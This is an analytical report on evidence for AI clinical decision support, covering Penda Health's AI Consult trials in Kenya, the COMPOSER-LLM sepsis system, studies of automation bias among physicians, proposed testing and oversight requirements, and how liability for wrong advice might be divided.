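Vendors are now moving from assistants to agents, which carry out tasks instead of only suggesting them. Oracle Health launched an agent that lets nurses search records by voice and fill in charts at the bedside (Pennic, *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation*, 2026). Heidi has extended its scribe into agents that carry out tasks arising from visits (Pennic, *Heidi II Launches Autonomous Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly Visit Tasks*, 2026). Epic is exploring agents for routine visits (Diaz, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*, 2026). These announcements and plans provide no evidence about patients.

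### The Kenyan studies

The most informative evidence from live care comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o at set points in a visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, yellow offers advice the officer can open or ignore, and red triggers a pop-up the officer must acknowledge.

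*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each clinic access to AI Consult. Outside physicians then graded the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which group they came from. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, which is one fewer visit with a diagnostic error for every 18 visits. They also made 13% fewer treatment errors. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

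OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyze it. A bigger concern is that the physicians graded clinicians' notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in those notes, so some of the improvement may be in record-keeping instead of care. The study also shows the risk of letting AI do the grading. Treatment errors fell by 22% when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the visits, compared with 13% when physicians did.

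A randomized trial then tested whether patients did better (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and randomized 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Researchers outside Penda and OpenAI led the trial, though three of its authors worked at Penda.

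| | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |
| Death or hospitalization | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30–1.94) |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | | | 1.74 (1.28–2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | | | 1.71 (1.25–2.34) |

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes the main result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. But before adjustment for clinic and clinician, slightly more patients in the AI group had a treatment failure. Some adjustment was necessary, as it was in SCREEN, the Saudi trial of sepsis alerts. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 585 patients without AI Consult and 90 with it, while another had 401 without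 it and 1,088 with it. The adjusted estimate is about five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, but the true effect could range from 13 fewer to one more.

The tool again improved the notes, as it had in OpenAI's study. The evidence that it changed treatment was weaker. Clinicians gave antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients with the tool and 79% without it, and they diagnosed and treated high blood pressure at similar rates. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 per patient it cost to run the language model.

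In the trial, a panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 20% of cases, partly followed it in 57% and did not follow it in 23%. The panel judged 72% of these decisions unjustified. Unlike sepsis alerts, which often failed because most were wrong, the advice at Penda often failed because clinicians did not fully act on it even when it was right.

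Penda had already seen this problem when it tracked how often visits ended with a red warning unresolved. In the first month of the earlier study, this happened only slightly less often among clinicians who could see the warnings than among those who could not. Penda then recruited clinicians to coach their colleagues and showed each clinician how they ranked, and the rate fell substantially. The randomized trial added no such incentives, which may help explain why its effects on care were modest.

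### Adding a language model to COMPOSER

The San Diego team behind COMPOSER has tried to reduce its false alarms with a language model. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025), Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues describe how COMPOSER-LLM works:

1. COMPOSER calculates its usual hourly score, which runs from 0 to 1.
2. If the score is above 0.75, the system sends an alert without using the language model.
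3. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model reads the notes and looks for signs of sepsis and of 18 conditions that resemble it, such as heart failure.
4. A separate formula uses those signs to rank the 19 conditions by likelihood.
5. The system sends an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

The team ran the system in silent mode on 754 emergency visits in May and June 2024. COMPOSER alone had a sensitivity of 70.8% and a PPV of 25.1%. Adding the language model raised the PPV to 58.2% and left the sensitivity unchanged. At these rates, about 70 patients would be wrongly flagged instead of about 290.

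The researchers counted errors in a way that makes the result look better than it would on a ward. An alert could fire if sepsis ranked anywhere in the top five, but for a patient without sepsis they counted it as a false alarm only if sepsis ranked first. If sepsis ranked third for a patient with heart failure but no sepsis, a nurse could get an alert that the study did not count as false. The study also excluded patients whose COMPOSER score never passed 0.5, including those with sepsis, so the 70.8% overstates the share of all sepsis cases that the system would catch.

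Some alerts may also repeat a doctor's suspicion, a problem similar to the one in v1, the first version of Epic's model. The notes suggest a bacterial infection partly because a doctor has written that one is possible. The team made no predictions after patients had received antibiotics, which limits the problem but doesn't rule it out.

Shashikumar and colleagues also tested a simpler design, in which the language model read the notes and answered directly whether the patient had sepsis. In an earlier group of patients, its sensitivity was only 34.4%, compared with 72.1% for the full system. The language model, Mixtral 8x7B, was small and is now old, so a current one would probably do much better. Clinicians never saw the alerts, so the study can't show whether any patient would have been treated sooner.

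### How a language model differs from a score

| | Sepsis score | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as correct | One label, such as Sepsis-3 | Graders' judgment of several claims at once |
| Threshold | A number the hospital can change | The wording of its instructions, or none |
| Changes | v1's weights stayed the same at every hospital | The supplier can replace the model and staff can rewrite the instructions |
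| Same patient data twice | The same score | Possibly a different answer |
| Persuasiveness | A number, often with little explanation | Fluent reasons, sometimes with citations |
| Checking it | Examine the patient | Examine the patient, and also check the reasoning and any sources |

A language model might recommend the right antibiotic for a patient's infection but overlook the patient's allergy to it, and also suggest an unnecessary scan. A single accuracy figure can't show that this answer is partly correct, dangerous and wasteful, so graders need separate scales for diagnosis, safety and unnecessary care.

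Unnecessary care is easy to overlook because each extra test may seem reasonable. Across 200 cases, language models recommended tests and referrals that cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended, according to Xi's *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (2026). Like false sepsis alarms, these recommendations take staff time and expose patients to tests they may not need.

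A language model can have something like an alert threshold. Penda controlled its red alerts by giving GPT-4o written examples of what should trigger one. Missing vital signs triggered a red alert, but Penda relaxed its rules on missing medical history after they set off too many warnings. A hospital with stored sepsis scores can calculate in a few minutes how a new threshold would have performed last year. But it has to rerun a language model on old visits to learn how new wording would have changed the alerts.

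In Korom and colleagues' study, the share of AI-group visits that triggered a red alert fell from 45% at the start to 35% by the end, as clinicians learned to avoid the alerts. Both figures are far above the 14% of visits that Epic's second version (v2) flagged at Tufts. Most of Penda's alerts may have been appropriate, but clinicians still tire of alerts that interrupt a third of visits.

Consistency is also a new problem, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and Penda's trial set it close to zero. COMPOSER-LLM ran each question three times and took the majority answer. If each run were right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, the majority would be right about 97% of the time. But if a misleading sentence in the notes caused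 the error, all three runs would probably make the same mistake.

A hospital should also check that the AI gives the same advice when people phrase a question differently, which repeating the same question doesn't test. For example, one nurse might type "Can he go home?" and another "Is there any reason to keep him?" about the same patient.

### Do clinicians accept wrong advice?

Automation bias, or relying too much on a computer's suggestions, is much older than language models. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they thought came from an AI. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

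Training physicians in AI doesn't stop its errors from misleading them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases. Those given suggestions with deliberate errors did significantly worse than those given correct suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better without AI.

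Citations may make wrong answers more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

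When the AI was wrong and a physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the citations may not have caused the whole difference, since physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support in the source. But the result is a good reason to doubt that adding sources makes a tool safe.

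Another study shows how easily researchers can overestimate automation bias. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 physicians conducted 260 consultations with simulated patients. The correct diagnosis was among the physician's top three in 74.6% of cases with AI help and 62.3% without it. When the AI was wrong, physicians who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time, compared with 39% for physicians who couldn't see it. Seeing the suggestion therefore explains at most 17 percentage points of the 56%, and that difference could be due to chance.

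There is less sign of automation bias in live care so far. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which a chatbot prepared patients for specialist visits. The researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who did not, which suggests the doctors had not simply copied its assessments. Penda's clinicians were more likely to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice blindly.

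These findings are compatible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. A physician in an experiment has little to go on except the written case and the AI's answer, while a physician in a clinic has the patient in the room and often has to do extra work to follow the advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to check. The danger of automation bias is therefore probably greatest with summaries of long records, which clinicians use because they have no time to read the originals.

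### The case that sepsis is a poor guide

There is a serious argument that few lessons from sepsis alerts apply to current AI. v1 was a simple regression that could not process clinical notes and was hardly better than chance at Michigan. Language models have improved a great deal since the trials described above. Chanda and colleagues tested models on dermatology cases published after the models' training data ended, and found an accuracy of 51% for Llama 4 and 77% for GPT-5 without added sources. v1's failure may therefore be a poor reason to demand years of tests for newer models.

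Even requiring a clinician to check the output may do harm. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues found that giving physicians GPT-4 did not significantly improve their reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but physicians using it did not clearly outperform AI alone. Medical Economics cites a review of 52 clinical studies with a similar result, and says that highly trained experts are especially likely to override good advice.

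Delay also harms patients, particularly where doctors are scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people. One of Penda's clinical officers told NPR that a yellow alert led her to listen to a baby's heart and find a defect she would otherwise have missed. Penda has more than 1,000 visits a day. If AI Consult does prevent five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, withholding it for a year would lead to about 1,800 more.

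The argument is right about accuracy. v2 fixed much of what was wrong with v1, and COMPOSER-LLM seems to have cut false alarms further. A hospital should not assume that a current language model is as inaccurate as v1.

But better models did not fix every problem. v2 still produced several false alarms for each case of sepsis, and COMPOSER's effect on deaths remains uncertain. At Penda, 92% of the reviewed advice was good, but the benefit to patients was still unclear. Conversely, v1 helped patients at MetroHealth get antibiotics sooner because the hospital had organized a good response. Accuracy can improve a great deal without a matching improvement in patients' health, and detecting that gap requires studying what staff and patients do.

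The studies of AI working alone are a reason to reconsider how clinicians and AI divide the work, but they mostly used written cases, for which someone had already examined the patient and chosen the relevant facts. The studies can't show that an AI would do as well with an incomplete record and no physician.

Testing also doesn't have to cause much delay. Penda's trial enrolled its patients in less than three months, and half of the clinicians had the tool throughout. A clinic that can't train all its staff at once can choose at random whom to train first, then compare their results with those of the staff still waiting.

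### Seven requirements, tested against sepsis

The sepsis record gives a way to judge proposed rules, which is to ask what each would have caught and at what cost.

**A declared label and time of evaluation.** If Epic had had to publish the label and time of evaluation for v1, outsiders could have questioned its use of billing codes in 2018. Vendors already have this information, so publishing it takes little work, but the federal rule requiring similar disclosures to users ends in December 2026. For a language model, vendors should disclose the grading instructions, who did the grading, and what the record contained when the model answered. If the doctor had already typed "pneumonia", a model that suggests pneumonia has not shown that it can diagnose it. Outsiders can see the odd counting rule for COMPOSER-LLM because it was published, but disclosure works only if someone reads it critically.

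**A silent local trial** would have shown Michigan, before any nurse saw an alert, how many cases v1 missed and how many alerts it produced. Such a trial takes about two months to a year, depending on how many patients a hospital sees, and requires time from staff who can analyze the data. Penda's tool has a similar "shadow mode".

Small samples can miss rare errors in open-ended output, though. Penda's audit of an earlier version of AI Consult found no unsafe advice in 99 usable cases. The trial's panel later put 1.1% of answers in its worst category. If that share of answers were unsafe, an audit of 99 would still find none about a third of the time. Silent mode also can't test a conversation, because the next question depends on the last answer. A small live pilot supervised by people, as in AMIE's approach, suits chatbots better. Live use can also reveal other faults. Penda discovered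 only after launch that its system became very slow when many clinicians used it at once.

**A limit on alerts.** If Michigan had limited the share of patients with an alert, it would have had to review v1 as soon as that share began to rise in March 2020, before nurses were overwhelmed. But a hospital that reaches its limit has to raise the alert threshold, and so misses more cases. For a language model, the limit should cover all interruptions, including correct ones. If a tool answers only when asked, tracking the extra tests it leads to and the time it takes makes more sense. In the Spanish simulation, AI help made consultations 11% longer, while at Penda the median visit took 11 minutes with or without the tool.

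**Oversight should require published independent tests.** The first version of Epic's sepsis model was on the market for about three years before anyone outside Epic published a test of it. An earlier test would probably have done more than any other measure here to warn hospitals. Somebody has to pay for the data and analysts, but one good study can serve hundreds of hospitals. A study of a language model has to report the exact version and the instructions given to the model, so that readers know what was tested. The test cases also need to be new or secret, because public exam questions may have been in the model's training data. Chanda and colleagues built one of their tests from recent case reports for this reason.

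**Outcome trials** would have prevented hospitals from treating the TREWS and COMPOSER studies as proof that those tools save lives. They are by far the most expensive requirement. A researcher on the Kenyan trial told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference, 14 times as many as the Kenyan trial enrolled. No single hospital could enroll that many, and the model would probably be out of date by the time the trial ended.

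It is more realistic to require outcome trials only for tools that interrupt clinicians, act on their own or are advertised as improving survival, and to run those trials across many sites. A general-purpose assistant has no single obvious outcome to measure, so researchers could combine a broad measure, such as unplanned returns within 14 days, with independent reviews of both the notes and what happened to patients.

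**Retesting after updates.** If a hospital moved from v1 to v2 and kept its old threshold, a retest would reveal the problem. Hospitals also need scheduled tests, because v1's problems in 2020 arose when the patients changed and the model did not. Any change to a language model, its instructions or its connection to the patient record can alter the output. During the Kenyan trial, a configuration error briefly gave some clinicians in the control group access to AI Consult.

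A hospital can save 500 past cases and run each one through the system three times after every change. At Penda's cost of 4 cents per patient, each round of testing would cost about $60. The main expense would be the time clinicians spend reading the answers that changed. The supplier also has to announce updates in advance and let customers keep the old version while they test the new one.

**Oversight should require a named person who can switch the tool off.** Michigan could pause v1 quickly because a committee had the authority to do it. This requirement adds almost no burden until someone switches the tool off, and then the hospital needs another way to do the work. A language model may perform many functions, so the named person should be able to switch them off separately, for example by stopping it from drafting orders while leaving summaries on. If the tool is an agent, that person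 also needs a list of what it has already done and what is still in progress.

That person can't rely on complaints alone. At the European hospital Yuksel describes, users sent less feedback once the assistant became routine, so the hospital needed automated monitoring too.

Sepsis models provide little evidence about agents that act without approval, since the main sepsis tools all leave the decision to treat to a clinician. A false alert wastes a nurse's time, but a blood test wrongly cancelled by an agent may go unnoticed. Until there is better evidence, it seems sensible to require a person's approval for any action that could harm a patient or would be hard to reverse.

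### Who should do the testing?

There is a case for making vendors do it, since they know how their models work, can spread the cost over every customer, and decide when to update. But v1 shows the weakness of leaving it to them, because the vendor also chooses how to define success.

Hospitals know their own patients and staff, and only they can test how an alert fits into their workflow. But many lack the capacity for testing, and in 2023 only 61% of hospitals with predictive models had checked the models' accuracy locally. Language models take more work to test. If a physician spends five minutes on each of 1,000 outputs, the review takes 83 hours. A small rural hospital is unlikely to find that time for each new version, but ten similar hospitals could split the review and spend about eight hours each.

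Independent laboratories could test every major version of a model on secret sets of cases from many hospitals. They would need protection from commercial pressure, because a laboratory that vendors choose and pay has a reason to be lenient. Their results could not replace local checks, because no health system could have learned from a central test which v2 threshold to use.

Unlike the others, regulators can keep a bad product off the market. But the FDA took almost 14 months to clear Bayesian Health's sepsis device, and a supplier could replace a language model several times in that period. Many tools for non-urgent decisions also fall outside the agency's device rules.

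Oversight would probably work best if vendors, laboratories, hospitals and regulators shared it. Vendors would pay for testing and publish the results, laboratories would repeat the tests on secret cases, and hospitals would run a short silent trial and monitor the tool afterwards. Regulators would enforce disclosure and order tools withdrawn. The main objection is cost, which could discourage small vendors and favor large ones. Matching the requirements to the risk would help, since a tool that drafts appointment letters doesn't need the same scrutiny as one that recommends drugs.

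### Who is liable when the advice is wrong?

In an American malpractice case, the usual question is whether the clinician acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have. A patient's lawyer can fault a clinician who uses AI for following wrong advice without checking it, or for ignoring correct advice that the software may have recorded in its log. In the Kenyan trial, the panel would have faulted clinicians for 716 of their 1,000 decisions about red alerts.

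Fear of blame could also change how clinicians use the software. A doctor who expects to be sued for ignoring a warning may order tests just to clear it, much as hospitals may give more patients antibiotics to meet a sepsis target.

Assigning responsibility according to what each party controls would be fairer than always holding the clinician responsible. The vendor would answer for false claims about accuracy and for updates it didn't announce. The hospital would answer for its thresholds, its local testing and failing to act on known problems. The clinician would answer for decisions they had the time and information to check. A nurse with two minutes to act on a summary of a 300-page record can't realistically verify the summary, so holding the nurse responsible for its errors would protect the vendor and the hospital without making the patient safer.

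Vendors can object that they don't control how a hospital uses their software, and that broad liability would lead them to add a warning to every answer or stop selling to small hospitals. The first objection is fair and is a reason to divide liability instead of placing it all on vendors. Either way, a court would need to know which version of the model was running, what the record contained at the time and what the clinician saw on the screen. Unless the hospital keeps those details for every answer, it may be impossible to establish whose mistake it was.
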